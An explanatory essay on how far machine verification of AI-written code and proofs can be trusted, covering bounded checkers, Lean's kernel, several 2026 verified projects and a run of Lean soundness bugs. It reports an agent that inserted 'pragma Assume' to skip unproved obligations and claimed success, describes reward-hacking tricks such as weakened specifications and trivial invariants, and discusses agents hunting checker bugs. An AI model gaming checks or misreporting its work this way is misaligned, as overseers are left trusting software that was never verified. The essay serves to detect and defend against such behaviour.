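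Vibecheck, which came second, had none. Its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote it from their instructions. It claimed 1,947 proofs in the main part of the competition, and no other tool refuted any of them. That is respectable evidence for an AI-written verifier, but only corroboration. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the verifiers missed most of the hidden counterexamples, so we shouldn't expect other tools to catch every false proof. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that others can check.

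### Bounded checkers on real and AI-written code

Two studies measured how often bounded checkers reach an answer on ordinary code. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) reran 2,005 checks that developers had set up in 24 open-source projects, using CBMC for C and Kani for Rust. Only 5% of the checks showed evidence of AI assistance. *Décalage* (Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues, 2026) ran the checker ESBMC on C++ functions written by four small language models, after two rounds of repair.

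| Result | Developers' checks (Kolyakov and colleagues) | AI-written functions (Mahmud and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 2,005 | 601 |
| No violation within the bound | 1,946 (97%) | 182 (30%) |
| Violation reported | 0 | 224 (37%) |
| Bound too small | 2 | not reported |
| Out of time or memory | 54 (3%) | 43 (7%) |
| Unsupported code or other failure | 3 | 152 (25%) |

The difference is weak evidence about the quality of AI-written code. The developers had chosen functions that suited the checker, written a short program called a *harness* for each, and presumably fixed the errors that earlier runs had found. Mahmud and colleagues allowed any input, gave the tool 30 seconds per function and didn't investigate the violations. ESBMC located 179 of the 224 violations in its own simplified models of the C++ library, so many of these may be false alarms. Most of the unsupported functions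 used parts of the library that the models lacked. The 601 functions came only from the 12% of outputs that compiled and had no unfinished functions.

A project that passes its developers' checks can still contain errors. The typical harness had seven lines, and where developers set a bound on loops, the median of the largest bound was only two. A bound of two can be enough if the unwinding assertion holds, but only for the inputs that the harness allows. The median check covered 98% of the lines it could reach, but in large projects the checks together reached only a small share of the functions. They covered at most 264 functions in any project, while the largest project had 12,570.

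Kolyakov and colleagues also found mistakes in the specifications of 35 harnesses, 34 of which still passed. One harness, for a Rust library called x86_64, should have checked the addresses for which a certain condition was false. The condition was that the address differs from A or differs from B, which is true of every address, so the harness checked no inputs. A solver then reports "no violation", just as it would for a correct program. One defence is to add an obviously false claim at the end of the harness and confirm that the checker rejects it.

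Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, had GPT-5.6 Sol translate Python programs into C so that CBMC could look for counterexamples. Half of the 206 programs were correct and half had known errors. CBMC reported 72 counterexamples, 65 for faulty programs and seven for correct ones. Most of the false alarms came from inputs that the programs were never meant to handle. The same problem arose when Lahiri used Dafny instead of CBMC, and the system rejected a correct function for computing 2^n modulo p because p could be −1.

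Lahiri counts any result other than a counterexample as no answer, even a clean run. His figures support this, because 38 of the 134 programs without a counterexample were faulty, and someone who accepted all 134 would have been wrong about 28% of them. Before the search, 50% of the programs were faulty, so finding no counterexample was some evidence that a program was correct, but far from proof.

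A timeout is even weaker evidence of correctness than a clean run. If a checker finishes at k = 100 but runs out of time at k = 150, the result for k = 100 still holds, and the unfinished search adds no guarantee. If it doesn't finish at any bound, the developer learns nothing about whether the program is correct. Counting the timeouts and unsupported functions in Mahmud and colleagues' experiment as passes would raise the share of accepted functions from 30% to 63%, although no more checks had succeeded. It would also reward a coding agent for writing code that the checker can't handle.

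Automatic repair loops need particular care because they can end without the program passing its check. Yuan and colleagues use bounded model checking on AI-written Python after the user has confirmed a plain-language description of the program. If the check fails, the system repairs the code and tries again until the code passes or it reaches its repair limit. Anyone who receives a program returned at the limit needs to be told that it failed its last check.

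## Proofs checked by a machine

A bounded check leaves out every run longer than the bound, but a proof can cover runs of any length. A loop repeats the same code on each pass, so an argument about one pass can apply to all of them.

### One argument for lists of every length

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, use a short search program as their example. Here is a version of it. It looks for x in a list a of n items, numbered from 0 to n − 1:

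```
i := 0
while i < n and a[i] ≠ x:
    i := i + 1
return i
```

The specification is that the program returns the position of the first x, or n if the list doesn't contain x. The invariant is that i lies between 0 and n, and none of the first i items is x.

1. At the start, i is 0. There are no items before position 0, so the invariant holds.
2. A pass happens only if i < n and a[i] is not x. If none of the first i items was x, then none of the first i + 1 is. The pass raises i by 1, which leaves it no larger than n, so the invariant still holds.
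3. The loop stops when i = n or a[i] = x. If i = n, the invariant means that x isn't in the list, and n is the right answer. Otherwise item i is x and no earlier item is, so i is the right answer.
4. Each pass lowers n − i by 1. Since n − i can't fall below 0, the loop does stop.

These four steps cover infinitely many lists, but only because the invariant is strong enough. If the programmer leaves out the condition that i is at most n, step 3 fails, because the invariant no longer rules out the loop stopping with i = n + 5. Dafny would then reject the program, although it is correct.

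### What the kernel checks

People make mistakes in arguments like this one, especially when there are thousands of steps. A proof assistant such as Lean therefore requires a *proof object*, a piece of data that records every step. In Lean, proof objects work like functions:

- A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.
- A proof of "P(k) for every whole number k" is a function that turns any k into a proof of P(k).
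- Induction makes such a function out of a proof of P(0) and a proof that P(k) implies P(k + 1) for every k.

For the search program, let P(k) mean that the invariant holds after k passes, if the loop gets that far. Step 1 proves P(0), step 2 proves that P(k) implies P(k + 1), and induction gives P(k) for every k. The proof object is finite because it contains a method for turning a proof of P(k) into a proof of P(k + 1), instead of a separate proof for each k.

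The *kernel* is the part of the proof assistant that checks proof objects. When a proof object applies "A implies B" to a proof of A, the kernel confirms that both occurrences of A mean the same thing. If the object supplies a proof of A only for non-empty lists, the kernel rejects it. The kernel doesn't have to find proofs, so it can be small. De Moura puts its size at a few thousand lines of code.

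People, language models and the parts of Lean outside the kernel find the proof. The largest of these parts is the *elaborator*, which turns the shorthand that people write into proof objects and runs small search programs to fill gaps. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a forum discussion that Jason Rute started in December 2025, Niels Voss calls the elaborator buggy. Its bugs are tolerable as long as the kernel rejects the faulty proofs that the elaborator accepts.

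Dafny and Verus translate a program and its specification into formulas and use a solver to check whether the formulas hold. Their users usually have to trust the solver and the translation, which are much larger than a proof assistant's kernel.

### Why it doesn't matter who wrote the proof

If a kernel is sound, every proof it accepts proves its statement, whether a mathematician, a language model or someone trying to deceive wrote the proof. Adam Langley writes in *We have proof automation now* (2026), on his blog ImperialViolet, that once the statement is correct, only the existence of a proof matters.

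Tests don't have this property. An agent that keeps trying faulty programs on random tests will sooner or later get one through. But if an agent writes a million bad proofs and then one that a sound kernel accepts, the accepted proof is as good as if the agent had found it at the first attempt. Nobody needs to know how many attempts there were, or whether the agent saw the checker's code. (Kernels have had bugs, though, and an agent that makes millions of attempts may stumble on one.)

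It still matters who wrote the statement. Terence Tao warned in a post that appears on hackers.pub that subtle errors in a formal statement can let somebody prove it on a technicality, particularly if an AI also wrote the statement. Kevin Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog, gives an example of a faulty statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. This slip is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement, but a slip that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous because the kernel will accept a proof of it.

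### The theorem about lean-zip

In early 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite the widely used compression library zlib in Lean. De Moura reports that Claude needed minimal guidance and had no special training in proofs. It first wrote a readable version, which passed zlib's existing tests, and then stated and proved theorems about it. The main theorem has four parts:

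| Part of the theorem | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(data : ByteArray)` | For any sequence of bytes |
| `(level : UInt8)` | and any compression level from 0 to 255, |
| `(hsize : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024)` | if the data is smaller than 1 GiB, |
| `decompressSingle (compress data level) = .ok data` | compressing it and decompressing the result succeeds and gives back exactly the same bytes. |

The number of inputs this covers has about 2.6 billion digits. No test suite could make a dent in it.

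De Moura explains the size limit, which the zlib format doesn't impose, as a by-product of the "fuel" Claude used in the proof. Lean normally accepts a function for use in proofs only with a proof that it always finishes. A common workaround is to give the function a counter, the fuel, that drops at each step, and to stop with an error when it reaches zero. The proof must then show that the fuel never runs out too early, and Claude chose a limit that was enough to complete its proof. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a 2 GiB file will come through compression and decompression unchanged, though it may well do so.

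The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the output follows the zlib format, or even that it is smaller than the input. If `compress` and `decompressSingle` both returned their input unchanged, the theorem would hold but the library would be useless. De Moura's description of the result as covering "the full zlib format" is easy to misread, because the theorem covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced. Other programs may use features of the format that this compressor never uses, and the evidence that lean-zip can read their files is ordinary corroboration from passing zlib's tests.

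The theorem doesn't cover speed or memory either. It treats the two functions as purely mathematical, so a compressor that took a year for each file would satisfy it, and one that ran out of memory halfway through could too. When de Moura wrote, Claude was still working on a faster version and a proof that it always gives the same results as the readable one. The theorem also doesn't cover damaged or malicious files, which matters for the later attempts to break lean-zip by fuzzing.

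### A table for Zstandard

Langley wrote a decompressor for Zstandard, a newer compression format, and had language models prove a theorem about one difficult part. Zstandard uses a table of *states*, in which common symbols get more states than rare ones. In each state, the decompressor outputs the state's symbol, reads a fixed number of bits, and adds their value to a baseline to find the next state. In Langley's example there are 16 states, and the symbol B has five of them:

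| State | Bits to read | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 to 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 to 11 |
| 8 | 2 | 12 to 15 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 15 | 1 | 2 to 3 |

Between them, B's states lead to each of the 16 states exactly once. A compressor needs this, because any symbol may follow B.

The theorem is that any table Langley's function produces has four properties. The table is the right size, each symbol has the right number of states, and every next state is valid. For each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

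Several models could prove this in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20-a-month subscription's quota. They had to change Langley's function first, because he had written it in a style awkward for proofs. For comparison, he cites seL4, an operating-system core that people verified by hand. Its engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming.

The theorem is about every table, but it would still hold if someone swapped two rows, because none of the four conditions depends on the order. The decompressor would then misread files. The theorem would also hold for a function that never produced a table. Langley used the three sample tables in the format's official description as tests, and these would catch both mistakes unless the faulty function happened to get all three right.

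Langley confirmed that the proofs compile and contain no `sorry`, Lean's marker for a missing proof. He didn't publish the code, so others can't check this. His decompressor is ten times slower than the standard one.

### Security software in SPARK

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a much larger project in which AI agents, first using GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8, wrote security software in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada. A tool called GNATprove breaks the claims about such a program into *proof obligations*, such as "this index lies within the array", and passes them to solvers. The tools proved all 49,280 obligations for the software's 77,700 lines of code. About a tenth of the obligations belong to a hash map (a kind of lookup table) whose code a person had written.

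The number of obligations is a poor guide to what the proofs cover:

| Software | What the tools proved | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Hash functions, AES encryption, X25519 key exchange | It computes the intended function | Published test cases |
| Encryption and signatures meant to resist quantum computers | Mostly just no run-time errors | Published test cases |
| Network protocols such as TLS and SSH | No run-time errors | Connections to existing programs |
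| Hash map written by a person | It computes the intended function | Unit tests |

A run-time error here is a fault such as an overflow or a read outside an array. A program can avoid all such errors and still give wrong answers. The agent's SSH program combined the correct inputs to each session key in the wrong order. All its proof obligations were proved and the connection opened normally, but the first encrypted packet failed when Philipp tried the program with OpenSSH, the standard implementation. In another case, an encoder was correct only for the smallest of several settings, and the published test cases for the larger settings exposed the error.

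For two obligations the solvers were not strong enough. The agent proved them in the proof assistant Isabelle instead, whose kernel checked each step.

Philipp supervised the agents but wrote no code or proofs. Two encryption schemes and the SSH prototype took about 16 hours of his time and €150 in model fees. For one of the schemes, he compares six hours of supervision with the six weeks a junior developer needed for similar work. That would be about a fortieth of the labour, or a twentieth if one counts the time spent reviewing and preparing the agent's instructions. As he notes, this is a single comparison, so the true ratio could be quite different.

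### Proofs with a hole in them

De Moura's claim that a proof "cannot be gamed" holds only if the proof is complete and proves the right statement. When Philipp's agent couldn't prove some obligations in an early version of one encryption scheme, it inserted `pragma Assume`, which makes GNATprove take a claim for granted, and reported success. Philipp's team found this in review and forbade it. The agent then began using another setting, `SPARK_Mode => Off`, to exclude pieces of code from the proof. Some code, such as the part that communicates over the network, legitimately needs that setting, so a blanket ban would not work and people still have to review where the agent uses it.

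A model can also learn such tricks in training. Ma and colleagues trained models with between 1.7 billion and 35 billion parameters to write programs together with their proofs, and ran an audit on every submission. The audit rejects a program, even if the verifier accepts it, when it finds any of these:

- a weaker promise about the result than the specification requires;
- a stronger condition on the inputs, which excludes difficult cases;
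- any other clause that the model has added, changed or dropped;
- an assumption, axiom or lemma that the verifier accepts without proof;
- an instruction to leave part of the program out of the verification.

A complete proof scores between 2 and 3, and a partial one between 0 and 1. Changing the specification brings the score below 0, and an unproved assumption brings it to −2 or less. Submitting nothing scores −1.5, so a model that can't find a proof does better by giving up than by assuming the conclusion. Ma and colleagues also fix the list of obligations in advance, because a model could otherwise raise its score with invariants such as "true", which always hold and prove nothing.

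After this training, the model produced verified programs for 93.5% of new tasks in a set of Dafny programs, up from 66.1%. Training that rewarded only complete success reached 71.0%. On SWE-Proof, which asks for proofs about changes to real Python projects, the success rate rose from 56.3% to 100%. Those proofs concern a separate model of the behaviour that each change should produce. When the agent also had to write the change itself, only 72.5% of its patches passed the projects' hidden tests.

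Lean proofs need a similar audit. A reviewer looks for `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof, for axioms beyond the three standard ones, and for differences between the theorem proved and the theorem claimed. According to Voss, some proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, a language model for writing proofs, were invalid. When one of Lean's search commands failed, a bug in the elaborator sometimes filled the gap with `sorry` without warning. Lean can list the axioms that a theorem depends on, and that list would have exposed the gap.

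To catch a changed statement, a trusted person other than the agent writes a *challenge file* with the theorem and a gap where the proof should be. A program called Comparator then checks whether the submitted proof proves that theorem. If the agent wrote the challenge file, it could change the theorem there too, and Comparator would not catch the change.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest test of machine-checked proof so far concerns the zeta function. For complex numbers s with real part above 1, the function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and mathematicians extend it to all other complex numbers except 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the function is zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at points whose real part is exactly 1/2. Whether he was right determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

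Mathematicians calculated zeros of the Riemann zeta function for decades without finding a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. By 2021 Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian had confirmed the hypothesis for every zero with an imaginary part between 0 and 3 × 10^12, more than 12 trillion zeros in all. Their result proves the hypothesis up to that height and corroborates it beyond. The Mertens conjecture, which would have implied the Riemann hypothesis, gives some reason for caution about the rest, because it was disproved even though it had held in every case anybody had checked.

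On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who had announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, and it also covered the generalised hypothesis for a family of similar functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. The only accompanying text was a four-page note, in which he wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

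IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that his employer, Anthropic, went public the same week. Mathematicians would have had good reasons to hesitate if they had needed to rely on his word, but they could run the checks themselves.

Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-written proof in Lean. On 21 November, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities reported that the proof met all four criteria:

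1. **Is the formal statement right?** Alpöge used the definition in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. People had written it before the proof existed, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it. It takes one line: if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same file of proof objects.
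3. **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent programs compared the theorem with a challenge file that used only Mathlib, and found that they matched.
4. **Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?** Lean's own kernel accepted the proof, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent.

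*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) is a detailed log of Sutherland's checks at MIT. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda, a kernel written in Rust, accepted all of it in 28 minutes. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of two checkers didn't support one construction in the proof, so they returned no verdict, which doesn't indicate an error.

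Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he compiled the files at the University of Waterloo, listed the axioms, and ran both Lean's kernel and nanoda without errors. He and Sutherland both used Claude Code to run their checks, but Claude only started the programs that did the checking, so one copy of Claude was not judging another's work. Both men published enough for anyone with a large computer to repeat the checks without Claude.

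The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case in one respect, because its statement is so short. Buzzard found that of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October batch that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. He also discusses the company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. To know what that proof establishes, one has to read about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most difficult ones carefully. Program specifications are often closer to this case. Even in SWE-Proof, the typical specification is 117 lines long.

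Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic and colleagues, again with Claude, published a much shorter version of the proof, at about 76,000 lines. It too passed independent checks. By early December critics had raised points about terminology and technique, but nobody had documented a fundamental error.

Explaining the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein's draft guide is 265 pages long, and its central inequality still depends on 13 hypotheses that the guide doesn't prove. Two other accounts are over 1,000 pages each. AI did much of the writing, and no independent person has reviewed them in full. On 2 December the Berkeley mathematician Olga Holtz published a six-page summary of the argument, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026).

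Some mathematicians object to this lack of understanding in itself. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a press report in which Brian Conrad of Stanford calls it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that one doesn't fully understand. Conrad's former student Alessandro Masullo had released an incomplete proof by a different method on the same day. Conrad has a point about what mathematicians owe each other, but it doesn't bear on whether the theorem is true.

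Human review gave less certainty in an earlier case. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that, after four years, 12 referees said they were 99% sure of Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that formalizing that proof took about 20 person-years. James Maynard of Oxford was 98% or 99% sure of the Riemann proof on the day of its release, before the checks had finished. His main reservation was whether the Lean code proved the intended statement.

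The audit has to start again with each new claim, as a later result shows. On 29 November Axiom announced an extension of the method to further zeta functions. Its code compiles, but it takes three published theorems as axioms. The kernel can't check whether Axiom has stated them correctly, so somebody has to compare each one with its source.

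## Errors in the proof checkers

A kernel is a program, and most kernels have not been proved sound. People trust them because they are small, experts have read them, and years of use have revealed few errors. This evidence is corroboration, so the earlier sections' conclusions about failed searches also apply to the checkers.

Ordinary use provides only limited evidence that a proof checker's kernel is sound. Mathlib contains more than 270,000 theorems by over 750 contributors, according to slides by Lean's developers. Nearly all of these theorems are presumably true, so they mainly test whether the kernel accepts valid proofs. A kernel that accepted every proof would also have accepted all of Mathlib. To test soundness, people have to give the kernel invalid proofs, and honest users rarely write the kind that might get past it.

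### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, is about repeatedly applying a rule to a positive whole number: if the number is even, halve it, and if it is odd, multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 7, this gives 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture states that every starting number leads to 1. It would be false if some number led into a loop that doesn't contain 1, or to larger and larger numbers without end.

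David Barina has confirmed the Collatz conjecture by computer for every starting number up to 2^71, or about 2.4 × 10^21. There is also reason to expect it to hold for larger numbers. Multiplying an odd number by 3 and adding 1 gives an even number, which can be halved twice on average before the result is odd. Each odd number is therefore typically about three quarters of the one before. This isn't a proof, since the same argument applies to negative numbers, where the rule produces extra loops, such as −5, −14, −7, −20, −10 and back to −5. *Conditional no-cycle proof for Collatz* (Merle, 2026) presents a Lean proof that positive numbers have no extra loops, but the proof assumes three claims, one of which is the result of Barina's computation.

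On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of the independent checker nanoda accepted it.

Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of `False`, which nobody can prove unless the checker or its logic is broken. Any statement follows from `False`, so the same error could be used to prove both the Collatz conjecture and its negation. The original proof therefore revealed an error in Lean but gave no evidence about the conjecture.

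skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the Lean team's explanation. The error concerned *nested* data types. A tree, for example, can consist of a label and a list of smaller trees, so that trees occur inside another type, the list. Lean's kernel turns such a definition into a simpler one and checks that. In unusual cases part of the original definition disappeared on the way, so the kernel never checked it, and Kumar's proof had an invalid expression in exactly that place. Normal use of Lean doesn't trigger the error, because the elaborator checks the whole definition first. To reach it, someone has to write a program that passes the definition straight to the kernel.

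Nanoda did check that part of the definition. But the older version had an unrelated error: it didn't check a name in one kind of expression, and the invalid expression was of that kind. It therefore accepted the proof, as did Lean's kernel, which never checked the expression at all.

Jeremy Chen had reported the error in nanoda, and its developers had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested that models had only just become strong enough to find such errors. If he was right, more discoveries should have followed in the next few weeks. Several did, although people were also looking harder by then.

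The Lean team pushed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report and released it the same day. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that Comparator, which checks that a submission proves the intended theorem, did not protect against the error. It also advised anyone who might receive dishonest proofs to update nanoda.

### Whether to doubt the conjecture or the checker

Experts suspected the checker long before they would have given up the conjecture, and Bayes' theorem explains why this was reasonable. Let p be the probability, before anyone sees the proof, that the claim is true. Let e be the chance that the checker accepts a proof of the claim if it is false. If a true claim is certain to get an accepted proof, the probability that the claim is true, given an accepted proof, is

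p / (p + (1 − p)e).

Here the claim is that the Collatz conjecture is false. Suppose that p is 10^-4. Nobody has measured p or e, so all the inputs in this table are illustrative:

| Assumed e | Possible reason | Probability that the conjecture is false |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | One checker | 9% |
| 10^-6 | Two checkers with e = 10^-3 each, failing independently | 99% |
| 10^-4 | Two checkers that share some errors | 50% |
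| 1 | A checker with an error that everybody knows how to exploit | 0.01% |

With one checker, an error in the checker is about ten times as likely as an error in the conjecture, but with two independent checkers, an error in the conjecture is about a hundred times as likely as an error in both checkers. Two checkers had accepted Kumar's proof.

Multiplying 10^-3 by 10^-3 was a mistake because it assumes that nobody is looking for a proof that gets past both checkers. The errors in Lean and nanoda were unrelated, but Kumar's proof combined them. A capable searcher succeeds whenever each checker contains an error and a single proof can exploit both. If each checker has a 10% chance of containing a usable error, independently of the other, e can be as high as 1%. The probability that the conjecture is false is then only about 1%.

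The formula can also give too high a probability, because it assumes that a true claim is certain to get an accepted proof. Even if the Collatz conjecture were false, a model might have only one chance in a hundred of finding a valid disproof. Allowing for that lowers the 99% in the table to 50%.

The same formula shows why mathematicians could reasonably reject the Collatz proof in July and accept the Riemann proof in November. Many of them already believed the Riemann hypothesis. For someone who gave it a 90% chance of being true, an accepted proof raises that to 99.99%, even with e = 10^-3. For a program with a 50% chance of being correct, an accepted proof raises that to 99.9%. So for most programs, an error in the kernel is a smaller worry than an error in the specification.

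This changes if the agent writing the proof is under pressure to get one accepted and can't find a valid one, because it may then search for errors in the checker. Kumar's proof shows that a model can help with such a search. The relevant e is then the chance that the search succeeds, which depends more on the agent and the number of attempts than on how the checker behaves with honest users.

### Nine errors in a month

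Three days before Kumar's proof, Lean's developers had released a fix for another kernel error. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, who found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This error was less serious than the Collatz error. A Lean file can run programs while Lean processes it, and exploiting the error required a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already get a false proof accepted in cruder ways, and the error didn't affect Comparator.

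Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists 12 changes to the kernel. Five of them fix soundness errors, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz proof, and a sixth fixes a possible one. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes four more ways in which Lean could have accepted a false proof:

| Where the error was | Fix released | What protected users, according to the release notes |
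|---|---|---|
| A missing check on one kind of definition (Hulin) | 22 July | Comparator |
| Nested data types (the Collatz proof) | 28 July | An up-to-date nanoda |
| The system that divides Lean code into modules | 10 August | Comparator |
| A clash with names the kernel uses internally | 10 August | Comparator |
| Recognising which types are propositions | 10 August | Checkers such as nanoda |
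| A shortcut in deciding whether an expression is a proposition | 21 August | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| Stored results of earlier comparisons | 21 August | nanoda |
| A counter that could overflow and corrupt memory | 21 August | nanoda |
| Old versions of an outside arithmetic library | 21 August | Checkers that don't use that library |

The error in stored comparisons shows how incompleteness can cause unsoundness. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions mean the same thing. Its test never accepts a false match, but it sometimes misses a true one, so it may match a with b and b with c but fail to match a with c. To save time, the kernel also stored matches in a way that linked a to c once it had confirmed the other two. That link was correct, but it meant the kernel could reject the match between a and c early on and accept it later. A carefully built input used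 this inconsistency to make the kernel produce two parts of a definition that contradicted each other.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found that error with the company's internal models and reported it. An OpenAI agent then wrote two false proofs based on it. OpenAI's models also produced a false proof that exploited the faulty shortcut for propositions. Lean's developers fixed that shortcut, then found the old version in another file and fixed it there too.

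Earlier searches for errors in Lean had a lower q than people assumed, as did the searches for counterexamples to the old conjectures that models refuted in 2026, so finding nine errors in a month doesn't mean that Lean had become worse. The fixes removed the known errors, but the rate of discovery makes it likely that others remained in late August. If strong models spend months attacking the corrected kernel without success, that will be better evidence of soundness than all the earlier years with few reported errors.

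### Errors outside the kernel

Lean can also accept a false proof when its kernel works correctly. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presents a very short false proof of the theorem. Anthropic's genuine formal proof takes 13 million lines. Trail of Bits found the underlying error while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review method.

The error was in a function that cuts a piece out of a string. Proofs in Lean use the mathematical definition of such a function, but Lean runs a faster compiled version. For certain extreme inputs, the definition gives an empty string, while the compiled version returned the whole original string. Lean lets proofs rely on the output of compiled code, so someone could use both versions to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction prove anything.

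Relying on compiled code adds the compiler to the *trusted base*, which is everything that must work correctly for the proof to be reliable. Lean records this reliance as an additional axiom. The usual audit, which lists a proof's axioms, would have caught the false proof by showing four axioms instead of the standard three. About three hours after the report, Lean's developers merged a fix for the part that made memory unsafe. They removed the remaining mismatch five days after the report.

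Verifiers without a small kernel have more code in which errors can hide. One example is Boogie, which produces the formulas for Dafny. Losavio, Paganoni and Furia (2025), in *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics*, tested it on three million random programs:

1. Their tool generated a program in a small part of Boogie's language. The program took no input and could run in only one way.
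2. The tool executed the program according to a formal definition of the language, to see whether any of its assertions failed.
3. It gave the same program to Boogie and compared Boogie's verdict with the result of the run.

In 65,332 cases, about 2%, Boogie reported a verification failure that the run didn't confirm. These false alarms are failures of completeness, not soundness.

Boogie and the tool that executes the programs can give different results even when Boogie is right. If a program loops forever just before a false assertion, Boogie correctly accepts it because no run reaches the assertion, but the other tool can only stop without a result. The formal definition might also contain mistakes, though Losavio and colleagues consider an error in Boogie far more likely because the part of the language they defined is so simple. Their tests therefore reveal little about the features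 they left out, such as assumptions and calls between procedures. The 2% figure is also not an estimate for ordinary programs, because they tested randomly generated ones.

### Smaller kernels

An obvious remedy is to put less into the kernel. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, responded to the Collatz case with a post on the blog Machine Logic, *Why is it all in the kernel?*, which criticises Lean for putting too much there. The kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, has about 500 lines and implements only a few simple rules. When a user defines a type of trees, code outside the kernel builds it from simpler objects and proves the rule for induction on trees step by step. A mistake in that code normally produces a proof that the kernel rejects. In Lean, the kernel generates the induction rule, so a mistake there can produce a false theorem.

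The errors of July and August support Paulson. Two of the nine were in the handling of nested data types, and the false proofs based on stored comparisons went through the same part of the kernel. Lean's design does keep many proofs short, because its kernel can evaluate recursive functions directly. Since August the kernel has checked each induction rule it generates, instead of assuming the rule is right. This makes a mistake in the generating code less dangerous without changing the design.

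Even a kernel of 500 lines depends on other software, including a compiler and something to manage its memory. The memory error was in the system that all Lean programs run on, and the arithmetic error was in a library that Lean's developers hadn't written. Paulson says he isn't gloating, since people have found soundness errors in Isabelle too.

### Independent checkers

Lean's slides list four checkers: the official kernel in C++, nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust, and lean4lean in Lean. If one checker accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one of them has an error. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that an error in one checker is unlikely to occur in another because they are written in different languages.

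A checker written in a different language can still share the official kernel's errors. Lean4lean uses a different language but had the same Collatz error, because its author had copied the design of that part. Nanoda accepted the false proof that exploited the shortcut for propositions. Using a different language can protect against errors in memory management or an arithmetic library, but it does little against a rule that both authors misunderstood. Having someone write a checker from a description of the logic, without looking at the existing code, would help more with that kind of error.

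Still, the release notes report that nanoda accepted the same false proof in only one of the nine cases, apart from the Collatz proof and the outdated version. The Lean team concluded from the Collatz case that independent checkers still work, since it took separate errors in two programs to get the proof through, but that users must keep both up to date. That is good advice. Anyone who has saved a proof object can also run it through a corrected checker years later, so an error in a checker needn't leave permanent doubt about the theorems it accepted.

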